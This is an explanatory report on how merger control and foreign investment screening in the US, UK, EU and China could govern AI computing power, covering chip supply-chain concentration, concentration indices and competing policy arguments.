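# Merger and foreign investment review as a tool for governing AI computing power

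## AI chips, computing power and how governments review deals

Governments review company deals mainly to protect competition and national security. In merger control, a competition authority assesses whether a merger or acquisition would harm competition. In investment screening, a government body assesses whether an investment, usually a foreign one, would harm national security. Together, the two can be called deal review. The reviewer can clear a deal, with or without conditions, or try to stop it, and in many cases can undo a deal that has already closed.

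Merger review and foreign investment review are both much older than modern AI. Congress passed the main American merger statute, the Clayton Act, in 1914, and President Ford set up the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) in 1975. They matter for AI because training and running the leading systems takes enormous amounts of computing power, or compute. In practice, compute means advanced chips, the networks that connect them and the data centres that house them. Few companies make those chips, and not many more own large numbers of them. When one of these companies buys another, or a foreign investor buys into one, government reviewers may get a say in who controls the hardware.

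### Why compute looks governable

Compute governance means influencing how AI develops by controlling, tracking or allocating compute. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) give the standard statement of the idea in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. They treat data, algorithms and compute as the three technical inputs to AI. Data and algorithms are intangible, and anyone with a copy can make another for almost nothing. Chips are physical objects, and Sastry and colleagues argue that four properties follow from this or accompany it.

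Large computing clusters are detectable because they use a lot of power and their buildings need permits and a grid connection. A cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips, for example, draws more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling. However, an owner could put a data centre underground or inside another industrial site, and an inspector who found the building would not know from that alone which models run there.

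Computing power is excludable, meaning that the holder of a chip can keep others from using it. Most AI developers rent their chips from a cloud provider, which can cut them off. Two users also cannot run the same chip at full capacity at the same time. Algorithms are harder to control once they are public. In the 1970s, the US government tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption method.

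Computing power is easier to measure than a research team's talent, because officials can count chips and look up their speed, memory and bandwidth.

The fourth property, a concentrated supply chain, matters most for deal review. If only a handful of firms make the chips and nobody can quickly replace them, a government with jurisdiction over those firms can influence the supply of most of the world's AI hardware.

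Sastry and colleagues think these properties could help governments in three ways: seeing who is building what (visibility), changing who gets compute (allocation) and acting against those who break the rules (enforcement). They sketch twelve mechanisms, including an international chip registry and hardware that several parties must unlock before a risky training run, but not merger control or investment screening. Deal review would fit best under allocation, since it affects who owns the firms that make and hold the chips. It also provides a little visibility, because the parties have to hand over documents.

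Governments currently regulate and support compute mostly through export controls, reporting duties for developers of large models, and subsidies for chip factories, rather than through merger and foreign investment review. BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, points out in its guide to the field that efficiency gains weaken such policies, because the compute needed to reach a given level of capability has been halving about every eight months. At that rate, a rule with a fixed compute threshold goes out of date quickly. Control over who owns a chipmaker should remain effective somewhat longer, since the most advanced developers still want every chip they can get.

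### The supply chain, layer by layer

Chipmaking begins with lithography, the printing of circuit patterns onto silicon. The newest chips need machines that use extreme ultraviolet light. Only ASML of the Netherlands sells these machines, because the other two large makers, Nikon and Canon, have not got the technology to work. *Competition in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (Jackson and Hogg, 2025), a background note for the competition committee of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), puts ASML's share of advanced lithography tools overall at more than 80 per cent.

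Engineers use specialised software to lay out and test chips. Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens together hold more than 60 per cent of the market for this software, but none has a lead like ASML's.

Nvidia leads in chip design, with more than 80 per cent of the graphics processing units (GPUs) that data centres use for AI. GPUs were first made for video games, but they suit AI because they do many calculations in parallel. Nvidia's lead comes partly from CUDA, the software layer through which most AI developers program its chips, which rivals have tried for years to replicate. Google and Amazon design their own AI chips that are not GPUs, and Nvidia's share of the computing capacity of all AI chips is a little over 60 per cent. *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* (Emberson) estimates that the total has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, so a company's share can shift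 within a year or two. Google's chips, called TPUs, are the main challenge to Nvidia at present. *AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that in October 2026 OpenAI said it planned to buy TPUs, Oracle became the first big cloud provider outside Google to offer them, and a filing by Anthropic tied roughly $400 billion of its compute commitments to them.

Nvidia owns no chip factories. Like Google and Amazon, it sends its designs to a foundry, a company that manufactures chips for others. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) took a record 72.5 per cent of the foundry market in the second quarter of 2026, according to figures from the research firm TrendForce in Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). Its nearest rivals, Samsung and China's SMIC, had 5.9 per cent and 5.4 per cent, according to the same data in Evertiq's *SMIC narrows gap with Samsung as global foundry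 revenue hits record* (2026). TSMC's overall market share understates its position in AI, because foundries also make cheap chips for cars and televisions. Jackson and Hogg cite a 90 per cent share of the most advanced chips, and a 2024 statement by TSMC's leadership that its technology went into 99 per cent of the world's AI accelerators.

AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory that sit beside the processor and feed it data. SK hynix of South Korea had 50 per cent of revenue from this memory in the second quarter of 2026. Samsung's share rose to 33 per cent, and *Samsung narrows HBM gap with SK hynix* (Jie, 2026) also reported the rise. Samsung may since have overtaken SK hynix. The investment bank Bernstein estimated third-quarter sales of $8.7 billion for Samsung and $7.6 billion for SK hynix, according to *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석* (권, 2026). Bernstein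 inferred these figures from regional export statistics. The third large supplier is the American company Micron.

Networking equipment lets thousands of chips work on one model. Nvidia also leads in this area. It entered by buying Mellanox, an Israeli-American maker of fast interconnects, and it sells nearly all equipment for the InfiniBand standard. The competing standard, Ethernet, has several strong suppliers, including Broadcom, Arista and Cisco, so a single market share for all networking equipment would not be very informative.

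Cloud providers fill data centres with chips and rent them out. Amazon is the largest, and together with Microsoft and Google it has over 60 per cent of the world market. That share covers all cloud services, including basic ones such as email storage. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Google had the most, roughly a quarter of the total.

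AI developers are at the end of the chain, and they mostly rent their compute. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI was using 10 to 15 per cent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI laboratories inside Google and Meta together were probably using less than half. This is the least settled layer of the chain, and the OECD notes that the lead in model capability has changed hands repeatedly while prices have fallen. But OpenAI and Anthropic have been adding compute faster than the world as a whole, and if their joint share kept growing by a third each year, it would double in about two and a half years.

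New firms find most of these layers very hard to enter. Jackson and Hogg list barriers such as chipmaking tools that cost hundreds of millions of dollars, factories that take years to build, and software that customers are reluctant to leave. They also warn against treating concentration as proof of wrongdoing, since a firm can earn a large share by making a better product. They note that the shares they report describe segments of an industry and may not match a "market" in the legal sense, a distinction that matters a good deal in merger control.

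### How merger control works

A horizontal merger joins two competitors, such as two foundries. Customers lose a choice, and prices may rise or quality may fall. A vertical merger joins firms at different stages of the same supply chain, such as a chip designer and the maker of a networking part. No competitor disappears, but the merged firm may now control something its rivals need and could deny it to them or supply a worse version, which competition lawyers call foreclosure. A conglomerate merger joins makers of products that customers buy together, and the concern is usually that the merged firm will tie one product to the other.

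The procedure has roughly the same steps everywhere. If the deal is above a certain size, the parties file with the authority. The authority makes a quick first check, which most deals pass, and opens a longer second phase for the rest. If it finds a problem, the parties can offer a structural remedy (selling a business) or a behavioural one (a promise about conduct, such as continuing to supply rivals). If no remedy is adequate, the authority tries to stop the deal. Countries differ a lot in who makes the final decision.

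In the United States, parties to a deal must file under the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act if its value exceeds a threshold that regulators adjust each year. The threshold was $126.4 million in 2025, and smaller deals above it must also meet conditions on the size of the companies. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) or the Justice Department reviews the deal, and the parties normally wait 30 days. If the agency wants more information, it issues a "second request" for documents, and a new 30-day wait starts only when the parties have complied, which often takes months. The Clayton Act prohibits deals whose effect "may be substantially to lessen competition, or to tend to create a monopoly". To block a deal, the agency must seek a court order, which a judge can refuse.

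Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can block a merger without a court order. Filing is voluntary, but the CMA can open a case on its own and may make companies reverse a deal they closed without notifying it. It has jurisdiction if the target has UK turnover above £100 million, or if the parties together supply at least a quarter of some category of goods or services in Britain and the deal adds to that share. A further test, in force since January 2025, covers firms with a 33 per cent share and £350 million of UK turnover, even if the target does not compete with them. The first phase of a review lasts up to 40 working days, and the second lasts 24 weeks, with a possible extension of eight weeks. The CMA considers whether it expects the deal to cause a "substantial lessening of competition". A group of independent panel members who did not take part in the first phase has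 made the decision in the second.

The European Commission reviews the largest deals in the EU, and national authorities review most others. The main threshold is a combined worldwide turnover above €5 billion, with at least two of the companies each having an EU turnover above €250 million. Companies that meet the threshold must file and wait for the review. The first phase takes 25 working days, or 35 if the companies offer remedies. The second takes 90 working days, which extensions can bring to 125. The Commission assesses whether the deal would "significantly impede effective competition", and it can itself prohibit the deal.

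The State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR) reviews mergers in China. Since January 2024, parties have had to file if at least two of them each have Chinese turnover above 800 million yuan and the parties' combined turnover exceeds 12 billion yuan worldwide or 4 billion in China. SAMR can also require a filing for deals below these thresholds. It has 30 days for a first review, 90 for a second and 60 more as an extension, and since 2022 it has been able to pause the review period. Under the Anti-Monopoly Law, it must block deals that eliminate or restrict competition, or that might, unless the parties can show that the benefits outweigh the harm or that the deal serves the public interest. SAMR may also consider how a deal affects national economic development, which is not a factor in the American test.

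A chip deal between two American companies can easily need approval from all four authorities, because each looks at sales in its own territory rather than where the companies are headquartered.

### Measuring concentration

To judge a horizontal merger, authorities often begin with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index. It is the sum of the squares of all market shares:

H = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

The index adds up the squares of firms' percentage market shares, so a monopoly scores 100² = 10,000 and a market of many tiny firms scores close to zero. Squaring makes large firms count for much more than small ones. In a market with shares of 80, 10, 5 and 5 per cent, the index is 6,400 + 100 + 25 + 25 = 6,550. If the leader buys one of the 5 per cent firms, the shares become 85, 10 and 5 per cent, and the index rises by 800 to 7,350. When firms with shares a and b merge, the index always rises by 2ab,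 which here is 2 × 80 × 5 = 800.

Under their 2023 merger guidelines, the two American agencies presume that a deal is unlawful if it adds more than 100 points to the index and leaves it above 1,800, though the parties can try to rebut this. In a market like the one above, the leader would trigger the presumption by buying even a 1 per cent rival, because the deal would add 2 × 80 × 1 = 160 points.

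Real foundry shares show much the same pattern. Besides TSMC, Samsung and SMIC, 金融界's *2026年第二季全球前十大晶圆代工产值环比增长11.5%再创新高，台积电以72.5%市占率居首，中芯国际排名第三* (2026) lists Taiwan's UMC at 3.9 per cent and the American firm GlobalFoundries at 3.2 per cent. Those five firms alone bring the index to about 5,350, nearly all of it from TSMC's share squared. If TSMC bought UMC, the index would rise by about 566 points. If UMC and GlobalFoundries merged, it would rise by only 25, which would raise no presumption of harm. This seems right, because the combined firm might even compete better with TSMC.

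A market's score on the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index depends on how the authority defines the market. If the market were only the manufacture of AI accelerators, TSMC's own figure of 99 per cent would give a score of about 9,800, and most other foundries would not be in that market at all. Lawyers in merger cases spend much of their time arguing over market definition.

The index is of little help for vertical deals. Suppose a firm with 80 per cent of the AI chip market buys the maker of a networking part that rival chip designers also depend on. Neither firm's market share changes, so the index doesn't change in either market. Yet the deal could do real damage, because the merged firm might profit by refusing to sell the part to rivals' customers. Say, with invented figures, that the part earns $500 of profit per server and the chips in a server earn $50,000. The merged firm loses $500 each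 time it refuses the part to a rival's customer, but it breaks even if about one in a hundred of those customers buys its chips instead.

Reviewers of vertical deals instead ask whether the merged firm could shut rivals out or whether those rivals could get the part elsewhere. They also ask whether shutting rivals out would be profitable, using the kind of calculation just given, and whether customers would end up worse off overall after allowing for any savings from the merger. The Commission's 2008 guidelines on such deals use the index as a filter. The Commission was unlikely to be concerned if the merged firm had under 30 per cent of each market and the index was below 2,000. Several layers of the AI supply chain fail that test before any deal takes place. The review then depends on evidence about margins, contracts and likely behaviour, which leaves the two sides more room to disagree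 than calculating the index does.

### How investment screening works

Investment screening has no equivalent of the index. Its reviewers assess threats, often based on secret intelligence, and publish far less of their reasoning than merger reviewers do.

The Treasury chairs CFIUS, a committee of government departments. The committee's *Annual Report to Congress* for 2025 lists the State, Defense, Justice, Commerce, Energy and Homeland Security departments as members, along with the White House trade and science offices. Most filings are voluntary. The mandatory ones are chiefly for deals that involve critical technologies or foreign-government investors. Parties can file either a short declaration, which CFIUS must answer within 30 days, or a full notice, which starts a review of up to 45 days. If the committee needs longer to review a notice, it can open an investigation of up to another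 45 days.

CFIUS clears a deal if no national security concerns remain unresolved. If some do, it can negotiate or impose a mitigation agreement, which is a binding set of security conditions. When it thinks no conditions would be enough, it refers the deal to the President, who has 15 days to decide and can suspend or prohibit the deal or order the buyer to sell. Only the President can formally block a deal, but the parties can withdraw first, in which case there is no public decision. The timetable can also be interrupted. In 2025, CFIUS had to pause the deadlines on active cases for more than 120 days in total because Congress had let the committee's funding lapse.

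Companies have two reasons to file with CFIUS even when they don't have to. CFIUS can review a deal that nobody filed, even after the deal is complete. A deal it has cleared gets a "safe harbor", which means that neither the committee nor the President will review it again unless the parties misled them or materially breached a mitigation agreement. By law, CFIUS must keep filings confidential, including the fact that a filing exists.

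Britain's National Security and Investment Act 2021 (NSIA) took effect in January 2022. It began with a list of 17 sensitive sectors, including artificial intelligence, computing hardware and data infrastructure. Anyone who wants to take more than 25 per cent of a company active in one of them must get approval first, and a deal that closes without approval is void. Outside those sectors, ministers can call in a deal for review, including a purchase of assets such as intellectual property, up to five years after it closes, provided they act within six months of learning of it. Officials have 30 working days to decide whether to call in a filed deal. A full assessment takes another 30, with 45 more if needed. A minister in the Cabinet Office makes the decision and can block the deal, unwind it or set conditions. Unlike CFIUS, the minister can review British buyers as well as foreign ones.

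EU member states screen investments under their own laws rather than through a single body of this kind, and a 2019 regulation set up a system for them to cooperate. A government screening a deal notifies the Commission and the other member states. They have 15 days to signal that they want to comment and generally 35 to do so, and the Commission can issue an opinion. The government must consider what they send, but it alone makes the decision, on grounds of "security or public order". In December 2025, negotiators for the member states and the European Parliament agreed on a revision to the rules. It requires every member state to have a screening law and to cover certain sensitive technologies, including AI and semiconductors, but leaves the final decision to national governments.

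China's National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) houses the office that reviews foreign investment for security, and runs it jointly with the commerce ministry. Under rules in force since January 2021, foreign investors must file before investing in defence-related businesses or taking control of a company in other important fields, including key technologies and major information technology products. The office has 15 working days to decide whether a review is necessary, 30 for a general review and 60 for a special review, and it can extend a special review. It assesses whether the investment affects or may affect national security, a phrase that no published definition narrows much.

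Merger review and foreign investment screening differ most in rights of appeal. In all four jurisdictions, companies can, in principle, challenge a merger decision before a court or tribunal. Screening decisions are much harder to challenge. American courts will not review a President's findings in a CFIUS case, although a federal appeals court ruled in 2014, in a case brought by the Chinese-owned company Ralls, that the buyer must be allowed to see and respond to the unclassified evidence. In China, a security decision is final.

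| Regime | Trigger | Test | Who decides | Powers | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US merger control | Mandatory filing above a yearly value threshold; agencies can also pursue smaller deals | May substantially lessen competition | FTC or Justice Department brings the case; a court can halt the deal | Settlement with remedies; court order to stop or unwind | Federal appeals courts |
| UK merger control | Voluntary filing; turnover or share-of-supply tests | Substantial lessening of competition | CMA | Remedies, prohibition, unwinding | Competition Appeal Tribunal, on judicial review grounds |
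| EU merger control | Mandatory filing above turnover thresholds | Significantly impedes effective competition | European Commission | Remedies, prohibition, unwinding | General Court, then Court of Justice on points of law |
| China merger control | Mandatory filing above turnover thresholds; SAMR can call in smaller deals | Eliminates or restricts competition, or may do so | SAMR | Conditions, prohibition, unwinding | Administrative reconsideration, then the courts |
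| CFIUS | Mostly voluntary filing, some mandatory; own-initiative reviews | Unresolved risk to national security | Committee clears or sets conditions; only the President blocks | Mitigation agreement; suspension, prohibition, forced sale | None on the President's findings; limited challenges to procedure |
| UK NSIA | Mandatory filing in listed sectors; call-in power elsewhere | Risk to national security | Cabinet Office minister | Conditions, prohibition, unwinding | Judicial review in the High Court |
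| EU investment screening | Set by each member state's law | Security or public order | National government, after comments from the Commission and other states | Set by national law; usually conditions or prohibition | National courts |
| China investment screening | Mandatory filing for defence-related investments and for control in other important fields | Affects or may affect national security | Office housed in the NDRC | Conditions, prohibition, forced sale | None |

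## Two arguments for using deal review

People who want governments to apply deal review to AI hardware usually have one of two aims. Some want compute spread among many companies, so that no small group decides who can build AI. Others want to keep rival states from getting compute, and they tend to see large domestic chipmakers and cloud providers as a national asset.

### Keeping compute dispersed

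The case for dispersal comes mainly from competition specialists and from critics of large technology companies. It has four premises:

1. Whoever controls compute has a large say in who can build AI, and on what terms.
2. It is bad for a few companies to have that much say.
3. Mergers and similar deals add to the control that the largest companies already have.
4. Stopping a deal is easier than breaking up the company that results from it.

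If all four are true, governments should look at deals over compute early and block the ones that concentrate it much further.

Belfield (2023) complained in *Compute and Antitrust* that competition specialists had spent years on personal data, platform pricing and online advertising while paying little attention to compute. The best-known computing cases concerned older technology, such as IBM's mainframes and Microsoft's PC software. Regulators had begun to study cloud providers but had not fully considered the cloud as an input to AI. Belfield thought this a serious gap because the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled about every six months from 2010 to 2021, and most universities and smaller companies could no longer afford to train a leading model.

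Researchers at the AI Now Institute, which campaigns against the power of large technology companies, describe this dependence in *Computational Power and AI* (Vipra and Myers West, 2023). They point out that a start-up that wants to build models generally needs cloud credits or a contract with one of the big providers. They cite the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, which reported companies spending more than 80 per cent of their capital on compute. Even Microsoft had begun to warn its shareholders that it might not get enough GPUs.

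Vipra and Myers West also think the owners of compute influence what kind of AI gets built. They draw on the computer scientist Sara Hooker's idea of a "hardware lottery", in which a research approach succeeds because it suits the chips that already exist. Neural networks, for example, made little progress for years until suitable hardware became available. A cloud company that has spent billions on data centres has good reason to promote very large models over approaches that need less compute.

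Letting a few companies hold this influence could do both economic and political harm. Vipra and Myers West expect dominant firms to overcharge the businesses that depend on them, and they worry that a failure at one provider would take down many services at once. The OECD notes that forecasts of large productivity gains from AI assume broad access to powerful and affordable tools, which depends largely on markets staying open to newcomers. On the political side, the AI Now Institute's *A Roadmap for Action* lists controlling access to infrastructure as one way the industry hoards power, alongside controlling information and supporting friendly politicians. Vipra and Myers West add that cloud companies defending their position release products before they are ready, though whether spreading power among more companies would make AI safer is a separate question.

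Deals add to this control in ways that may not show up in market shares. The OECD's *Executive Summary of the Roundtable on Competition in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (2026) reports that competition officials and experts who met in December 2025 described access to compute as central to competitive advantage for the companies that need it. A company that buys a supplier can decide who gets that access first. Jackson and Hogg point out that foreclosure can be profitable in a fast-moving market even if it loses money at first, because rivals that cannot get a key part may never grow large enough to compete. A dominant company can also make a "killer acquisition", buying a young firm to shut down a product that might have become a threat.

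In *Aggressively Weaponizing Scaled Assets to Lock In Absolute Advantage*, a chapter of a 2024 AI Now report on European policy, the competition economist Caffarra argues that reviews based on market shares let through deals in new markets, where no company has a large share yet. Caffarra thinks this is why Facebook was allowed to buy Instagram and WhatsApp. She wants reviewers to ask instead which key inputs the buyer controls, including chips, compute and data, and whether the deal would help it occupy a new field before anyone else can. She calls the harm the "weaponization of scaled complements", meaning that a company extends its power into the next market by using large assets that nobody else has.

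The last premise, that preventing a problem is easier than fixing it later, has the clearest historical support. In 2009, the European Commission fined Intel €1.06 billion over rebates that it said had kept computer makers from buying a rival's processors. After several appeals, the EU's highest court upheld a ruling that had struck down the fine, but that was in 2024, 15 years after the fine was imposed. By then, the most valuable chips in the industry were Nvidia's GPUs. Merger reviews, by contrast, take months, and in most large deals the companies must stay separate until the review ends.

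Belfield adds practical reasons why merger control is powerful in this industry. Several authorities will normally review a large chip deal, and one firm refusal can be enough to end it. The parties cannot in practice leave out the part of the business that serves the objecting country, because a chip designer's engineering and sales are too integrated. Merger contracts also tend to set a date after which either side can withdraw, so a long investigation can end a deal even without a prohibition. Nvidia abandoned its $40 billion purchase of the chip designer Arm in 2022 after American, British and EU authorities all raised objections.

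Merger control is one of four branches of competition law that Belfield would apply to compute, and the only one Belfield discusses at length. Another is the law against abuse of dominance, which covers a powerful company's conduct whether or not it buys another company. Belfield's example is an FTC investigation of Amazon's cloud business. Cartel law could apply if chipmakers agreed among themselves on security features for their hardware. State aid law limits the support that governments in the EU can give to particular companies, and is relevant to chip factory subsidies under the European Chips Act.

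Belfield argues that compute suits all four branches because officials can count and divide it. An authority could split a cloud provider into two companies with similar numbers of data centres of similar quality. It could not split a research team this way, because members might resign, and it would struggle to say how much data is too much. Breaking up compute is therefore more feasible than breaking up most other sources of market power, though the authority would first have to win its case.

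Jackson and Hogg give more cautious advice. They want authorities to examine deals between companies that do not compete directly, and to watch for purchases of promising young firms. Since these firms have little revenue to analyse, reviewers may need to read the buyer's internal documents and ask why it is paying so much. They should also consider what would happen without the deal, because the start-up may run out of money. Jackson and Hogg think powers to call in small deals for review are useful, but warn that heavy or inconsistent use would leave companies unsure of the law. They conclude that merger control, deterrence and advocacy (efforts to persuade companies and other parts of government) may be particularly important while the industry is young.

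That falls short of a policy of dispersing compute. The Open Markets Institute's *AI and Market Concentration* comes closer, urging American, British and EU authorities to use existing merger laws to block AI mergers and partnerships that threaten competition.

### Keeping compute out of rival states' hands

The national security argument is based on the view that advanced chips and AI are sources of state power. A government that cannot develop them at home may be able to buy a foreign company that has, or a stake that gives it access to the company's engineers and designs. Investment screening can block these purchases. People who hold this view usually also want domestic firms to be rich enough to stay ahead, since keeping a technology from a rival is of little use if the rival soon develops something better.

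President Biden's *Executive Order on Ensuring Robust Consideration of Evolving National Security Risks* (September 2022), usually cited as Executive Order 14083, was the first formal presidential direction to CFIUS on which risks to consider. It elaborates on two factors already in the law, supply chains and American technological leadership, and adds three more: patterns of investment across an industry, cybersecurity, and Americans' sensitive data. It lists microelectronics and AI, among other technologies, under both supply chains and leadership.

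The order requires CFIUS to assess supply chain risks by considering how many alternative suppliers exist, including in allied countries, and how much of the chain the foreign investor already owns or controls. To assess risks to technological leadership, the committee must consider whether a deal could reasonably lead to future advances that would undermine national security, so it can object to a buyer even if the target's present products are harmless. It must also consider the investor's ties to third parties, because a buyer from a friendly country may have a partner from a hostile one.

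The order emphasizes the risk that a foreign investor could gain control of a technology "part-by-part" by buying one small company after another, without any single purchase looking dangerous. CFIUS should therefore judge each deal in light of earlier ones, and it can ask the Commerce Department who has been buying what in the industry. But the order does not change CFIUS's jurisdiction, so none of this applies to a purely American merger. Most of the instructions also include the qualifier "as appropriate".

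Biden's order never names China, but President Trump's policy, set out in the White House's *Memorandum on America First Investment Policy* (2025), does so throughout. The memorandum accuses the Chinese government of steering investment into American companies to obtain technology and leverage, often through partner firms or funds in third countries. It also argues, on grounds of reciprocity, that the United States should not let China take over American infrastructure because China does not let American companies take over its critical infrastructure.

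The America First policy eases restrictions on foreign investors in proportion to the investors' "verifiable distance and independence" from China and other adversaries. Investors from favoured countries get a fast track. The government is to use every legal instrument, including CFIUS, to keep investors affiliated with China out of American technology and other strategic sectors. Passive stakes from all foreign investors remain welcome if they carry no votes, board seats or access to non-public technology.

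The memorandum also sets out changes to CFIUS. The administration wants more authority over "greenfield" investments, in which a foreign company builds something new instead of buying an existing business. This could matter a good deal for data centres. The administration also wants to restrict adversaries' access to American talent and operations in sensitive technologies, especially AI, and to base mitigation agreements on specific steps that a company can finish by a certain date rather than open-ended obligations. Some of this may need new legislation, and the memorandum refers to consulting Congress.

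The memorandum presents open foreign investment as a way to get AI built in the United States, with help from allies that have large sovereign wealth funds. It is much more restrictive about outbound American investment, and promises to consider new limits on investment in Chinese semiconductors and AI.

Neither presidential text deals much with one American company buying another. Ronel (2025), in *Regulating AI Power*, a law student's column for the *Harvard Business Law Review*, extends the argument to such deals. Ronel argues that an American company that buys an AI start-up early gets its patents and engineers before a foreign rival can, so slow or hostile merger review could deprive the country of technology. Ronel wants clearer and faster routes to approval, perhaps including safe harbours, for acquisitions of AI firms that plainly matter to national security. Ronel also thinks merger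 law should leave room for "strategic consolidation".

Ronel accepts that killer acquisitions are a real danger and does not want to reduce scrutiny across the board. The column cites the economists Cunningham, Ederer and Ma, who found that drug companies were 23.4 per cent less likely to develop a project they had bought if it overlapped with their own. But the argument for size has some force in chips. Jackson and Hogg note that a company needs great scale to cover the industry's fixed costs. On the national security view, a country that insisted on five medium-sized chip designers might end up with none at the frontier.

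China's leaders make their own version of the argument, which they call technological self-reliance. Xi Jinping said in 2018 that China could not get core technologies by asking, buying or begging for them. In 2020, the Communist Party's Central Committee made self-reliance in science and technology a strategic support for national development. On this view, a country that depends on foreign chips can develop only as far as its suppliers' governments allow. American export controls have given Chinese officials good reason to believe this.

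According to *AI Dealmaking in an Era of Industrial Policy* (2026), an overview by the international law firm Freshfields, China's 15th Five-Year Plan treats AI as a strategic priority. The firm expects that merger review may become tied to self-sufficiency and control over important technologies, especially when a deal involves compute. Self-reliance would give Chinese reviewers reason to keep foreign buyers away from Chinese technology. It would also give them reason to intervene in mergers between foreign companies, which could bring one of China's suppliers under American control. China also pursues self-reliance by turning down foreign chips it could buy. Jackson and Hogg report that it has restricted companies' use of Nvidia's chips to help its own chipmakers.

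### Where the two arguments agree and conflict

Both sides think it matters who owns the chips, and would much rather review a deal before it closes than afterwards. An early review takes some staff time and delays the companies by a few months. Once a deal has closed, it is harder to undo because the companies combine their teams and share their designs, and customers sign new contracts. Security officials have an extra reason to act early, because a buyer forced to sell the company would still know how its chips work.

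Merger review and foreign investment review also involve similar concerns. Caffarra's complaint about serial acquisitions by large technology companies closely resembles the warning in Order 14083 about losing control piece by piece. When CFIUS asks how many alternative suppliers exist, it is asking much the same question as a competition authority worried about foreclosure.

The conflict is clearest when a dominant domestic company wants to buy a domestic rival. Suppose an American company with 80 per cent of the AI chip market bids for an American competitor with 5 per cent. The American merger guidelines would presume the deal unlawful, and a supporter of dispersal would block it. CFIUS would have no say. A security official who wants a national champion might approve the deal quickly, reasoning that the larger company could spend more on competing with China. Another might well object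 that the armed forces would lose an alternative supplier.

Suppose that the smaller company is failing and the only other bidder is foreign. The case for dispersal favours the foreign bidder, whose purchase would keep a second supplier in business. The America First policy would probably allow this if the bidder came from an ally and had no Chinese ties. If the bidder were Chinese, the policy would favour refusal, even if the market leader then bought what was left.

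These cases reflect a disagreement about whether to count companies or countries when judging how concentrated power is. A world with one giant American chipmaker and one giant Chinese one would have two centres of power, but a customer who could buy only from the local giant would have no choice of supplier. Jackson and Hogg think trade barriers could lead either to new competitors that eventually sell worldwide or to separate supply chains for separate markets.

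The European Commission is trying to pursue both aims. Freshfields reports that the Commission's draft merger guidelines recognise scale, investment and resilience as possible benefits of a merger, but also add new grounds for objecting to deals that entrench a dominant company. The EU also wants to depend less on foreign cloud providers. If two large European cloud companies proposed to merge, their combined size could count both for and against the deal.

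## Two arguments against relying on deal review

People who want to disperse compute and people who want to keep it from rival states disagree about which deals reviewers should stop, but both want some stopped. Other writers doubt this would help. Some think a concentrated industry is safer, so dispersing compute is the wrong goal. Others accept one of the two goals but think reviewing company deals is a poor way to reach it.

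### Fewer developers to supervise

Governments employ few people who understand how the leading AI developers work. Suppose an agency has 60 such specialists. If five companies train the most powerful models, it can assign 12 specialists to each, enough to read internal test results and question the engineers, but if 60 companies train those models, it can assign only one to each.

The number of developers also matters because a single careless one may be enough to cause a disaster. If each of n developers has a chance p of a serious failure in a given year, the chance of at least one failure is:

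P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If p is 2 per cent, the yearly risk is about 10 per cent with five developers and about 45 per cent with thirty. The formula assumes that developers fail independently and that p stays the same however many there are. Critics can dispute both assumptions, and a failure at a very large developer might do more damage.

Some AI safety writers have taken this reasoning a long way. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes a worldwide moratorium on developing advanced AI, with a single international laboratory exempt. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo and colleagues, 2025) is a scenario of how AI might develop, not a recommendation. In one ending, the American government makes the leading company's rivals sell it most of their compute. This raises the leader's share of the world's AI compute from 20 to 50 per cent and gives it room to work on safety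 without falling behind China. In a milder version of the idea, OpenAI's 2018 charter promised that the company would stop competing with a safety-minded project, and help it instead, if that project came close to building human-level AI first.

Concentration might also make safety easier to pay for. A team that tests models for dangerous abilities costs about the same whether the developer has a million customers or a billion, so a larger company spends less per customer. A developer with a rival one month behind has reason to skip some of the tests. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, argue that competition can lead AI companies to invest too little in safety, a concern that researchers have also explored with formal models of AI races. They propose cooperation between companies rather than mergers. But competition law restricts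 some agreements between rivals, and those restrictions would no longer apply between two laboratories that merged.

Davidson and Hadshar (2024), of the research group Forethought, consider much of this case in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* and argue against a single project. A single project would end the race among Western companies but might intensify the one with China, and it would leave a few people with enormous power and no domestic rival to check them. Supervision could also weaken, because a government that relies on one supplier for its most capable AI would find it hard to suspend that supplier's licence.

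### Start-ups that need a buyer

Critics of merger enforcement are more worried about its effect on investment. A venture capital fund makes most of its money from the few start-ups that succeed, usually by selling them to a larger company rather than listing them on a stock exchange. Dushnitsky and Sokol (2022) argue in *Mergers, Antitrust, and the Interplay of Entrepreneurial Activity and the Investments That Fund It* that restricting such sales would reduce the funding start-ups receive.

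Chip companies should be especially sensitive to this, because they spend heavily before they sell anything. Suppose a new chip designer needs $80 million and has a one in ten chance of being sold for $1 billion. The expected return is $100 million, so the investment is just about worth making. If reviewers rule out the largest buyers and the next bidder would pay only $600 million, the expected return falls to $60 million. Investors would then not fund the company, and the market would lose a competitor without any authority knowing.

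There is evidence for this effect. *Venture Capital Investments and Merger and Acquisition Activity Around the World* (Phillips and Zhdanov, 2017) found that venture investment rose after countries passed laws that made takeovers easier, and fell after American states passed laws that made them harder. However, those laws covered takeovers in general, not specifically purchases by dominant companies. *Kill Zone* (Kamepalli, Rajan and Zingales, 2020) examined large purchases of software companies by Google and Facebook, and found that venture investment in similar start-ups fell by more than 40 per cent in the three years after such a purchase.

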